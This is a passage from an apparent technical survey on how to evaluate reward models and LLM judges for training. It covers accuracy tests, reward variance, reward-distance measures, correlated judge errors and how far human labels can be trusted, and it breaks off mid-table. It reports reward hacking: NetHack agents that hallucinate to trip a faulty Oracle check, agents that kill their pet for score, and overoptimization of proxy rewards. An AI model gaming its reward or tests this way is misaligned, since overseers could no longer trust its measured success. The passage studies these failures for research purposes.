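| Test | What it measures | What it needs | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
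| Accuracy on fixed pairs | How often the reward ranks two items as a reference does | Labelled pairs | It ignores the size of score gaps, and the pairs may not resemble what the policy writes |
| Reward variance | How far the reward separates the policy's likely answers | Samples from the policy | A wrong reward can also have high variance |
| EPIC and STARC distance | How different two reward functions are | A reference reward | A small distance can hide an error on rare behaviour |
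| Correlation with a value function | Whether the reward is higher in more promising situations | A good policy to estimate values from | The agent may earn more by staying in a promising situation than by finishing |
| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | Whether total rewards rank whole episodes as a person does | Episodes ranked by a person | It misses exploits that none of the episodes contain |
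| Policy outcome | How well the trained policy does | A training run and an evaluator | It also reflects the algorithm, exploration and chance |

### When more accurate judges trained worse policies

Judges are usually tested by their accuracy on fixed pairs, because one labelled set can be used to test every judge. But a more accurate judge can produce a worse policy when used for training. In Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiment, thinking judges, which reason before choosing, agreed with the reference evaluator on held-out pairs of human-written stories more often than answer-only judges did at all five sizes. Yet policies trained with answer-only judges reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings.

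| Policy | Judge | Answer-only lead in peak rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead of 126 points corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. Five of the intervals lie above zero, but they account only for uncertainty from sampling the comparisons. Each judge had only one training run in each setting, so it is unknown how much the leads would change in a second run.

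Accuracy also did not identify the best version of a single judge. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4B Thinking judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

The two kinds of judge differed in training as well as reasoning, because only the Thinking judges were trained with reinforcement learning, so these results don't show that reasoning makes a judge a worse source of reward. With untrained 4B judges, reasoning gave the higher peak (542 compared with 476), but after training it gave the lower one (803 compared with 961). The judges' training may have caused this reversal, although these too were single runs.

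Accuracy can fail as a test of a reward because it counts every mistake equally. In DPO, the method used here, a wrong label pushes the policy away from the better story. If Δ is the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss, the gradient for the wrong label differs from the gradient for the right one by β∇Δ, which depends on the pair. Two judges that make equally many mistakes can therefore push the policy in different directions. A judge's accuracy may also be different on the policy's own stories. Raychev and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but did not measure it.

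### Earlier tests of accuracy as a predictor

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, varied accuracy deliberately. They fitted ten reward models to preference data in which they had randomly reversed different shares of the labels. Each model served in turn as the true reward, with the other nine as proxies. For each of the 90 combinations, they measured the proxy's accuracy and the share of the possible improvement that it delivered:

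(J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀)).

J is the average true reward, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimised for the proxy, and π* is the policy optimised for the true reward with the same settings. The shortfall is a form of regret, the true reward lost by optimising the proxy instead of the true reward.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Proxies of similar accuracy still led to quite different results. Under PPO, accuracy on mathematics pairs hardly predicted the outcome on mathematics prompts (0.15, compared with 0.61 for best-of-n). The set-up probably helps accuracy predict results, since the ten reward models differed mainly in random label noise and would have shared many systematic biases.

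Random noise is the case in which accuracy should work best. Under the normal-noise model described earlier, an accuracy of A means that a share

cos²(180° × (1 − A))

of the gain in proxy reward is real. That is 25% at an accuracy of two thirds, 50% at 75%, and 90% at 90%. When Wen and colleagues compared their reward models with this relationship, they found outliers. With one choice of true reward, optimisation hardly ever lowered it, while with another it did so for nearly every proxy, at similar levels of accuracy.

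Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human votes to measure the outcome. Nine reward models each chose among answers to the same 8,000 prompts, and DPO trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set of choices. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, cast 12,190 votes. Some of the results bear directly on size:

| Reward model | Accuracy at picking correct answers | Rating of the trained policy |
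|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 60% | 1204 |
| None (starting model) | – | 1178 |
| InternLM2 20B | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 61% | 1172 |

Each rating has a margin of error of about 10 points. The 20B InternLM2 model was slightly more accurate than the 7B one, but the policy trained with it was clearly worse. Training with the 340B model did not improve the starting model.

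Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on ordinary human preferences predicted the final ratings better than any other measure they tried, including accuracy on correct answers. They report a correlation of 0.77 between their tests and the ratings. Scores on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, correlated negatively with the ratings, so the choice of pairs mattered a great deal. A reward model's accuracy in ranking 20 well-known chatbots overall had almost no predictive value, even though that ranking was also based on human preferences.

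But with nine reward models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The experiment also used one starting model and a fixed set of answers, so the policy had little chance to find and exploit a reward model's errors. Even so, a reward model's accuracy on its weakest kinds of prompt predicted the ratings better than its average accuracy did, as one would expect if training exploits weaknesses.

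In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) examined what makes a good set of pairs. They tested 14 reward models on mathematics problems, where correctness provides a clear reference. They measured each model's overoptimization under best-of-n sampling as the area between the true and proxy reward curves, divided by the area under the true curve. They then checked how well 16 accuracy test designs predicted this measure.

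| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Variance explained (r²) |
|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from a version of GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a random model | 0.82 |
| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | 0.94 |

The first design follows the mathematics part of RewardBench, where human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written ones averaged 407. A reward model could therefore often tell them apart by length without checking the mathematics. Matching the style and using several answers prevents this. But the tests that tracked overoptimization most closely were not the best at predicting PPO results. One test had an r² close to 0.9 for overoptimization and 0.74 for PPO, while another reached 0.83 for PPO.

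Even a good set of pairs doesn't test how well a reward model works with a particular policy. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench 2 predicted the results of best-of-n sampling well, but PPO could do much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different model lineages. The highest-scoring reward model is therefore not always the best one to train with.

How well a benchmark appears to predict training results also depends on the statistic used. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared its new benchmark's ranking of reward models with the ranking of PPO results. The match scored 0.93 on NDCG, which mainly measures whether the best items are near the top, but the ordinary rank correlation was only 0.37. An older benchmark scored 0.66 on NDCG with a rank correlation of 0.03, so NDCG can be fairly high even when two rankings hardly agree.

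### Reward variance

Accuracy depends on which answer gets the higher score, but not on how much higher it is. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that the gaps can decide how fast a policy improves. Reward variance is the average squared distance between the scores of the policy's answers and their mean:

Var = E[(r(y) − E[r(y)])²], with answers y drawn from the policy.

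Suppose a policy gives a good answer half the time, a fair answer half the time, and an awful one almost never. Two rewards rank all three correctly:

| Answer | Reward X | Reward Y |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 1 |
| Fair | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Awful | 0 | 0 |

Rewards X and Y both have 100% accuracy and the same range, but their variances are 0.16 and 0.0006. The push towards the good answer is p(1 − p) times the difference in reward between the good and fair answers, where p is the probability of the good answer. This push starts at 0.2 for X and 0.0125 for Y, so a simple policy with one adjustable score per answer takes 16 times as long to improve by the same amount under Y. A larger learning rate could compensate here, but it might destabilise training on prompts where Y separates the answers well. Best-of-n sampling does equally well with either reward because it uses only the ranking of the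 answers, which may help explain why accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than PPO results.

Razin and colleagues derive a general lower limit on training time that grows as Var^(−1/3), where Var is the variance of the reward, so a thousandfold fall in variance raises the limit tenfold. In the extreme case, the variance is zero because the judge gives every answer the same score, as the 32B image judge in the PromptEcho experiments often did.

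The theory was tested by training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with several rewards on a common scale. One large reward model served as the true reward. Proxy rewards were fitted to different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from other models. A flattened copy of the true reward kept the answers in the same order but had smaller gaps between their scores.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
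|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy fitted to the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy fitted to half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy fitted to other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Flattened true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the flattened reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one proxy worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell.

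After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.40 with accuracy. The correlation with accuracy was negative partly because the comparison included a reward built to be accurate but slow. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

High reward variance alone does not guarantee a large rise in true reward. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, the least accurate model had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own score but not the largest rise in true reward. The best reward model also differed between policies, since a reward model may give one policy's answers clearly different scores and another's nearly the same score. Reward variance therefore has to be measured for each policy.

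*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) suggests that reward benchmarks should also report calibration, which measures whether the size of a score can be trusted, not only the order of scores. Calibration would catch some of what accuracy misses, but it may not predict training results. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, a standard measure of calibration error correlated only weakly with the outcome, at 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO.

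### Comparing reward functions directly

If a reference reward is available, it may seem easiest to compare its numbers with the new reward's numbers. But two rewards can look very different and still ask for the same behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that this happens with potential shaping, which gives every state s a potential Φ(s) and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ into

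r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole episode, the added terms cancel except for the starting potential, so they change every policy's total reward by the same amount and don't affect which policy is best.

In this example, an agent moves along a corridor from A to B to C to the goal, with γ = 0.9. The original reward is 1 at the goal. The potentials of A, B, C and the goal are 0, 1, 2 and 0.

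| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 |
| B to C | 0 | 0.8 |
| C to goal | 1 | −1 |
| Discounted total | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The correlation between the two columns of step rewards is almost −1, although the rewards are equivalent. The agent also cannot gain by stopping at C to avoid the −1, because each step of waiting there gives a reward of −0.2 and the discounted total is 0, the same as under the original reward.

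EPIC, introduced by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2021) in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, removes shaping before comparing. It replaces each reward with

C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′)],

where S and S′ are randomly drawn states and A is a random action. Any potential cancels out of this expression. If ρ is the correlation between the two converted rewards, the EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. For the two corridor rewards it is 0.

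The random draws are also a weakness, because they combine states that may never follow one another in the real environment. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *STARC*, a family of distances that can take the environment's actual transitions into account. They proved an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret in terms of STARC distance, so a small distance guarantees little loss and a large one means some policy choice could lose a lot. Using the actual transitions requires knowing or estimating how the environment behaves.

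Both distances need a reference reward, which is missing when a language model judges essays or conversations. (For the kneeling robot, people could supply one by labelling poses.) A single answer to a prompt has no intermediate states, so the equivalent of shaping is adding a constant to every answer's score for that prompt. Comparing score differences between answers to the same prompt cancels the constant.

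### Low error and high regret

A reward can also be close to the reference on nearly all the data and still lead to a bad policy. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers:

| Answer | Frequency before training | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

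On answers drawn from the starting policy, the proxy has a correlation of 0.88 with true quality and correctly ranks 92% of differing pairs. But the proxy is highest for the third answer, which is the worst. Maximising the proxy therefore lowers the policy's average quality from 0.74 to 0.4, even though 0.9 was achievable.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that this problem is general. Average error weights each mistake by how often it appears in the data. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mistake on an answer that makes up 2% of the data adds at most 0.02 to the average. So for any level of error above zero, there are data distributions in which a bad behaviour is rare enough to receive a high reward without raising the average past that level. Optimisation can then make the behaviour common. Similar problems remain when training includes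 a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

They also proved that, for a given distribution that covers every possibility, a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret. However, the required error gets lower as the rarest behaviours become rarer. With language models, almost every possible answer is extremely rare, so a benchmark score of 95% or even 99% doesn't guarantee low regret. The theorems describe the worst case and don't establish how often a real reward model will fail in this way.

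### Correlation with a value function

In games and robotics, a judge usually compares moments in an episode rather than finished work. One test is whether the judge's reward is higher in states from which a good player goes on to do well. A value function gives the expected total future reward from each state under a particular policy.

In 2024, Klissarov and colleagues applied this test to rewards fitted to a language model's preferences, as in their Wordle experiment. In three environments, the rewards correlated more strongly with the value functions of agents late in training than with those of less skilled agents. The rewards also correlated more strongly with these value functions than the environment's own reward did.

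With a sparse reward, an agent has to learn which early steps led to success. A reward that resembles a good value function provides some of that information immediately. In a small grid world where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door to reach a goal, the judge's reward was high for picking up the key and for opening the door. An agent trained on this reward reached a high success rate in a fraction of the steps needed by an agent that received a reward of 1 only at the goal.

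Computing the values for the test requires a good policy or a way to construct one, but in a new task, a good policy is usually what the reward was supposed to produce. Any fault in the environment's reward also affects the test, because the value function predicts that reward.

A reward that correlates perfectly with the values can still produce the wrong behaviour. In the corridor, the values of A, B and C under the original reward are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Suppose the agent instead earns the value of each state it enters, and 1 at the goal, where the episode ends. Going straight to the goal earns a discounted total of 2.61, but stopping at C and collecting 1 on every step earns 9.9. The experts who designed rewards for the hungry and thirsty agent made much the same mistake when they rated how good each situation was. Motif prevents this kind of waiting by dividing its reward by the cube of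 the message count, but you can't tell from a correlation with values whether a reward has such a safeguard.

The same values work well as a shaping potential. The agent then earns 0 for every step on the best route and a negative amount for any mistake, such as −0.1 for waiting at C. Klissarov and colleagues discuss another remedy, which is to add some of the next state's estimated value to the ordinary reward and reduce the discount factor to match. This gives the agent less reason to collect the bonus repeatedly.

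### Ranking whole episodes

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient avoids both the reference reward and the value function. Muslimani and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. A person ranks several trajectories, which are records of what an agent did over an episode, and the reward ranks them by their discounted totals. The coefficient is a version of Kendall's rank correlation. Without ties, it equals

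(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs.

Four trajectories make six pairs. If the reward's ranking matches the person's on five of them, the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

The coefficient uses totals, so it tests the quantity that the learning algorithm maximises. It would expose the waiting problem in the corridor if one of the trajectories showed the agent standing at C, since a person would rank that below reaching the goal. Potential shaping doesn't affect the coefficient when the trajectories start from the same state. In a study with 11 practitioners, they chose rewards that trained good policies 41% more often when they had access to the coefficient.

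The main weakness of checking how a reward ranks recorded trajectories is that the check misses errors in behavior nobody has recorded. The designers of the boat race would have needed a recording of a boat circling in the lagoon, which they had no reason to make before an agent discovered the trick. The check also ignores how much the rewards for different trajectories differ and how often the reward arrives. A reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere can rank every trajectory correctly and still be too sparse for an untrained agent to learn from.

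### What policy outcomes add

Training a policy tests the reward on the behaviour it encourages, which no fixed set of pairs or trajectories can do. But training gives a good result only if the algorithm finds that behaviour, so the same reward can succeed with one algorithm and fail with another. Wen and colleagues got different results with best-of-n sampling and PPO, and Razin and colleagues found that the ranking of reward models changed with the starting policy.

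Chance also affects the results, even within a single run. At step 450, Raychev and colleagues' policy trained with an ordinary 4B Thinking judge had a rating of 414, while a policy whose judge had been trained for the task had a rating of 577. Ten steps later, the ordinary judge's policy was ahead, 542 to 501. An evaluator who tested the policies at only one of these steps would have reached a different conclusion about which judge was better depending on the step. Comparing several runs with different random seeds, at steps fixed in advance, reduces this risk, but it multiplies the compute needed for a test that already takes more than any other.

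Exploration experiments can mislead in a different way, because a reward can help an agent learn without expressing the goal. In NetHack, agents reached the third level only when Motif also rewarded events such as opening doors, which were not goals in themselves. A higher success rate in such an experiment shows that the added reward guided the agent to useful experience, but not that maximising that reward alone would complete the task.

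Training with and without the environment's reward helps to separate the two. In the grid world, suppose a judge rewards the agent once for picking up the key and once for opening the door, but not for reaching the goal. Adding this reward to the environment's could lead the agent to the goal much sooner, but training on it alone would give the agent no reason to walk through the open door.

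## What stands in for human intent

Most of the experiments so far measure success with a stand-in for what people want. The NetHack tasks use a check written into the environment, the PaLM 2 study uses human raters' choices, and the story-writing study uses another language model. If the stand-in is wrong, a larger judge model or a more detailed prompt can seem to improve a reward without bringing it closer to what people want.

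### How NetHack agents "found" the Oracle

In NetHack, the Oracle lives more than five levels down, but the oracle task counts as done whenever the Oracle's symbol appears on a square next to the agent.

Klissarov and colleagues looked at how their successful agents played and found that they almost never went past the first level. The agents, trained on the judge's reward plus the task's own reward, had learned a different way to pass the test:

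1. The agent stays alive for thousands of turns until it meets a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It kills the mold and eats the corpse, and its character starts to hallucinate.
3. The game now shows monsters as random other creatures. The agent finds a monster and avoids fighting it, even if the monster attacks.
4. If the agent survives and the hallucination lasts long enough, the monster eventually appears as the Oracle, and the environment records a success.

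Neither reward alone led to this behaviour. Agents trained only on the task reward learned nothing useful, and agents trained only on the judge's reward played sensibly but never found the Oracle. Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, meaning that two rewards produce acceptable behaviour separately but unwanted behaviour when added together.

The faulty test was there from the start, although the name could suggest that adding the rewards created the fault. An agent trained on the task reward alone played too poorly to exploit the test. With the judge's reward, the agent learned to survive and fight, and the exploit requires both. A better judge could therefore make this kind of exploit more common, and the success rate would rise with it.

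The researchers also trained agents on a corrected task, in which finding the Oracle counts only if the agent isn't hallucinating. Agents trained with the combined reward still solved it, though less often than the original task. Those trained with the judge's reward alone did only slightly better than agents trained without a judge. These results appear only as curves, so the size of the drop is hard to state. Still, they show that the judge's reward could help with the intended task, though less than the original success rate suggested.

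### The same request in different words

Rewording the prompt removed the exploit without changing the test. The new prompt called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked which one was more likely to show improvement, and told the judge to comment on its uncertainty. It kept the hint about scoring points. With this prompt, the agents went down the dungeon to look for the Oracle.

Klissarov and colleagues' explanation is that the wording changes some of the judge's preferences, which changes the fitted reward and therefore which strategy the agent discovers. They don't identify which preferences are responsible. For instance, the request to comment on uncertainty might have led the judge to answer "neither" more often, which would bring some rewards closer together.

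Adding a hint to a prompt changes its wording as well as its content, and on the oracle task a change in wording was enough to produce a different strategy. This complicates any claim that added information improved a reward. Comparing one prompt with another can't separate the two effects. A fair test would use several wordings with the hint and several without it, then check whether the difference between the two groups is larger than the differences within them.

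The hint experiment in the original study is less exposed to this problem because it used the score task, where rewording made no significant difference. There are many ways to earn points in NetHack, so a small change in the reward still leaves the agent with a good strategy. The task of finding the Oracle defines success much more narrowly. Wording is therefore likely to matter most on tasks where success depends on discovering one particular strategy.

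### What the game score leaves out

Even a score that works as designed can reward behaviour that people would avoid. Each NetHack character starts with a pet kitten or little dog that can help it fight and pick up objects. Killing the pet earns the player points and stops the pet from killing monsters the player could have killed for points. Agents trained on the game's reward killed their pet 99.4% of the time (± 0.63%). Agents trained only on the judge's reward did so 33.4% of the time (± 25.14%), even though they reached a higher score.

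The wide margin on the second figure means training runs differed a lot, so the judge's reward made pet killing less common but did not reliably prevent it. That reward also came from only one prompt, and when the researchers told the judge to prefer combat, it favoured attacks on the pet too.

The agents also differed in ways that a single score would not show. Those trained on the game's reward hurried down the dungeon before they were strong enough for its monsters. Those trained on the judge's reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. Klissarov and colleagues describe this behavior as closer to how people play, but they base that judgment on measures like these and their own knowledge of the game, not on ratings from players.

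### The ceiling on agreement with people

Human labels avoid the problem of a badly written test, but people make mistakes and disagree. Suppose two people each pick the better of two answers 85% of the time, with independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in

0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 74.5%

of cases. A perfect judge would agree with either person only 85% of the time, because the person's label is wrong in the other 15%. More generally, if a judge is right with probability q and the labels are right with probability h,

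label agreement = qh + (1 − q)(1 − h).

Lee and colleagues concluded that their best judge did well in absolute terms because it agreed with human raters on 78% of pairs of Reddit summaries, while an earlier estimate for the same dataset found that human raters agree with one another on 73% to 77% of pairs. But that estimate covers the whole dataset, and they tested the judge only on pairs where the human rater was highly confident. People probably agree more often on those pairs. If the labels there were 95% correct, two raters would agree about 90% of the time, well above the judge's 78%.

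The formula gives the accuracy that each PaLM 2 judge would need to reach its measured agreement:

| Judge | Measured agreement | Accuracy if labels are 85% correct | Accuracy if labels are 95% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 68% | 64% |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 84% | 76% |
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 90% | 81% |

Random label errors therefore make the benefit of size look smaller than it is. The 15-point gap in label agreement between XS and L would correspond to a 22-point gap in accuracy with the noisier labels and a 17-point gap with the cleaner ones. Label errors also make the curve level off below 100%, so a plateau in agreement doesn't necessarily mean larger judges have stopped improving.

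The calculation fails if people make the same mistakes. Suppose all raters choose a longer but worse answer in the same 15% of pairs and are right about the rest. They are still 85% accurate, but now they agree every time. A perfect judge scores 85% against their labels, and a judge with the same bias toward length scores 100%. High agreement between raters therefore doesn't show that their labels are correct.

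Measured agreement also depends on which items are in the test and how the question is asked. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) collected five human labels for each item, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. The language-model judge matched the most common human label more often when people agreed more, so a test made only of clear cases would miss most of the disagreement. Even on the items with full agreement, the judge scored 0.93 with a two-way label but 0.63 with a rating scale.

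A fairer comparison measures people and the judge on the same items. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people checked whether chatbot responses broke a given rule, with two labelling each response. The judge agreed with a person 86.7% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. With only 90 responses, that difference is well within the margin of error.

### Whose intent counts when people differ

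The ceiling calculation assumes that one answer really is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the reasons raters disagree in human preference datasets into ten categories. Most disagreements came from causes such as ambiguous requests and different tastes in response style, not from careless mistakes. The paper also reports that neither standard reward models nor language-model judges account for this kind of disagreement.

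Suppose 60 out of 100 people prefer a short answer to a certain question and 40 prefer a long one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the short answer's reward is higher by log(60/40), or about 0.41. The gap would be the same if everyone preferred the short answer but 40% of the labels were mistakes. A policy that always writes short answers disappoints 40 people out of 100 in the first case and pleases everyone in the second, but the two cases can't be told apart from the reward or the label agreement.

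A larger judge may predict the majority's choice better, but it can't infer which group a particular user belongs to unless the prompt contains some sign of it. The missing mission in the BabyAI experiment left the same kind of gap. A prompt that describes the user or states a preference for short answers could fill this gap. It might also lower the judge's agreement with the pooled labels while making the reward better for that user, so the added information would look harmful in an experiment that measured only agreement.

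The pooled preference can also belong to a group that nobody chose. In the story-writing experiment by Raychev and colleagues, the labels come from Reddit votes on individual stories, so no reader had to compare the two stories in a pair. The labels reflect what was popular among people who voted on those posts, which may not be what a person asking a chatbot for a story wants.

### Evaluators that make the same mistakes

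The story-writing experiment used the same language model, trained on the votes, to label the judges' training data and to rate the finished policies. Its ratings may therefore have favored the same mistakes that the judges rewarded. Using a different model as the evaluator reduces this risk only if the two models make different mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. It builds on an earlier formula,

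similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In the simplest version of the similarity measure, two models agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. Two models with 90% accuracy would agree on 82% of questions if their errors were independent. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for the probability each model gives to every answer, and whether two wrong models chose the same answer.

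Nine language models judged written answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions, without seeing the correct answers. The similarity between each judge's mistakes and each model's was measured separately, using multiple-choice versions of the questions. Judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. For example, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judged 71% of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's answers correct, but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice questions and the Llama model 51%.

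A model that resembles a good judge is likely to be good itself, so some of that correlation reflects the model's quality. After the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the models being judged, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. They were mostly lower for larger judges. In the Qwen2.5 family, the correlation was 0.60 with the 7-billion-parameter judge and 0.42 with the 72-billion-parameter judge.

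Larger judges may thus favour similar models less, but Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make mistakes that are more alike. They compared 130 models with others of about the same accuracy from different developers. If the trend continues, it will become harder to find an evaluator that is both good enough to assess a strong policy and independent of the judge used to train it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows how shared mistakes distort the scores language models give each other. A model acting as judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would give the same answer itself. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or family. They underrated more accurate models because they marked some correct answers as wrong.

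For yes-or-no questions, this can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly. Policies A and B both get those 80 right, and A gets 5 more right while B gets 15 more. Both differ from the judge only where the judge is wrong, so the judge gives A a score of 95 and B a score of 85. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that this reversal occurs whenever the better models get right everything the judge does. Real models' correct answers overlap less neatly, but Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate on the exam-style benchmark MMLU, still ranked the benchmark's ten best models badly out of order.

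A related problem could arise in Raychev and colleagues' experiment if, as training changes the stories, the evaluator and the judges fall back on preferences inherited from the Qwen3 models they were built from. To check for this, the researchers suggest comparing the evaluator with its original version on human stories and on stories from early and late in training. If the two versions agree more and more on late stories, the evaluator's choices may no longer reflect what it learned from the votes. Even then, only human readers could tell whether the stories had become worse.

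### How many human labels a judge can replace

A developer can correct an evaluator's bias with a small number of human labels. Suppose an evaluator approves 70% of 10,000 answers. People check a random 200 of the 10,000, and their approval rate is 6 points lower than the evaluator's on the same 200. The corrected estimate is 64%. The 70% figure is precise because it comes from 10,000 verdicts, but the precision of the 6-point correction depends on the 200 human labels.

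Dorner and colleagues worked out how much the evaluator can help at best. If ρ is the correlation between its verdicts and the correct ones, an unlimited supply of its verdicts increases the value of each human label by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − ρ²).

They then proved that ρ² is at most one half if the evaluator is right no more often than the model it assesses. The factor is then at most 2, so 1,000 human labels plus any number of model verdicts are worth no more than 2,000 human labels. In their tests, the factor was usually below 2. The clear exception was when leading models assessed the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

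The correction is necessary even when an evaluator's agreement with people is high. An evaluator that agrees with the correct verdicts 85% of the time could overrate one policy by 15 points and underrate another by 15. Without further information, it can't reliably rank two policies unless they differ by more than 30 points, and leading models often differ by only two or three.

The limit is looser when judging is easier than doing the task. If the evaluator makes half as many mistakes as the policy, the factor can reach 4. A larger evaluator therefore saves more labels only if its accuracy improves relative to the policy's. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) identifies conditions under which corrected verdicts give a more precise result than human labels alone. The advantage is greatest when about half the answers are good, and it grows with the evaluator's accuracy.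 This finding is compatible with the limit, since a method can be more precise than human labels alone and still save no more than half of them.

Some human labels are necessary, however many comparisons an LLM judge makes. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparisons alone can't separate an answer's quality from the judge's bias toward certain kinds of presentation. If a judge always picks answers with headings, those answers may be better, or the judge may favor headings regardless of quality. A few trusted labels can test which is true, and so can comparing the same content with and without headings.

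### Why a panel adds less than it seems to

Using several evaluators from different companies looks like a way around shared mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested how independent such panels are. They estimated how many independent judges would give as much information as a panel of n judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is now the average correlation between the judges' errors. The table gives results on the same 400 pairs from RewardBench.

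| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| 3 Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| 6 leading models and 5 small open ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models came from different companies but made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their majority vote was barely more accurate than the average model. Adding small open models made the errors more independent, but the strongest trio was still more accurate, so independence isn't a goal in itself.

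Part of the high correlation may come from the labels. If 4% of the labels are wrong, three flawless judges will all appear to make errors on exactly those pairs, and their errors will have a correlation of 1. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly reversing up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation for their main panel of ten open judges. But those judges make many errors of their own, while for a judge with 92% accuracy, wrong or debatable labels could account for much of the remaining 8%.

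*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) raises the same question. It compared language-model judges with another kind of model built to check criteria. The two made correlated errors and agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was overly literal reading, conventions that the rubric left unstated, similar training or disagreement among the human raters.

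In other cases, models agree on something that people don't want. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tests whether model judges can predict people's preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, with "tie" as a third option. A majority vote of eight judges matched the human label only 47.9% of the time in one condition and 50.4% in the other. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge trained on human preferences did better than the panel. The panel lacked information about how people feel about advertising, and adding judges who also lacked it couldn't fix that.

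### What people thought of the trained policies

The most direct check is to show people what a policy does. Lee and colleagues did this for policies trained on PaLM 2 L's labels and policies trained on human labels. Evaluators compared the policies' summaries and helpful answers with the starting model's. For harmlessness, they rated each answer separately.

| Task and measure | Starting model | Trained on human labels | Trained on PaLM 2 labels |
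|---|---|---|---|
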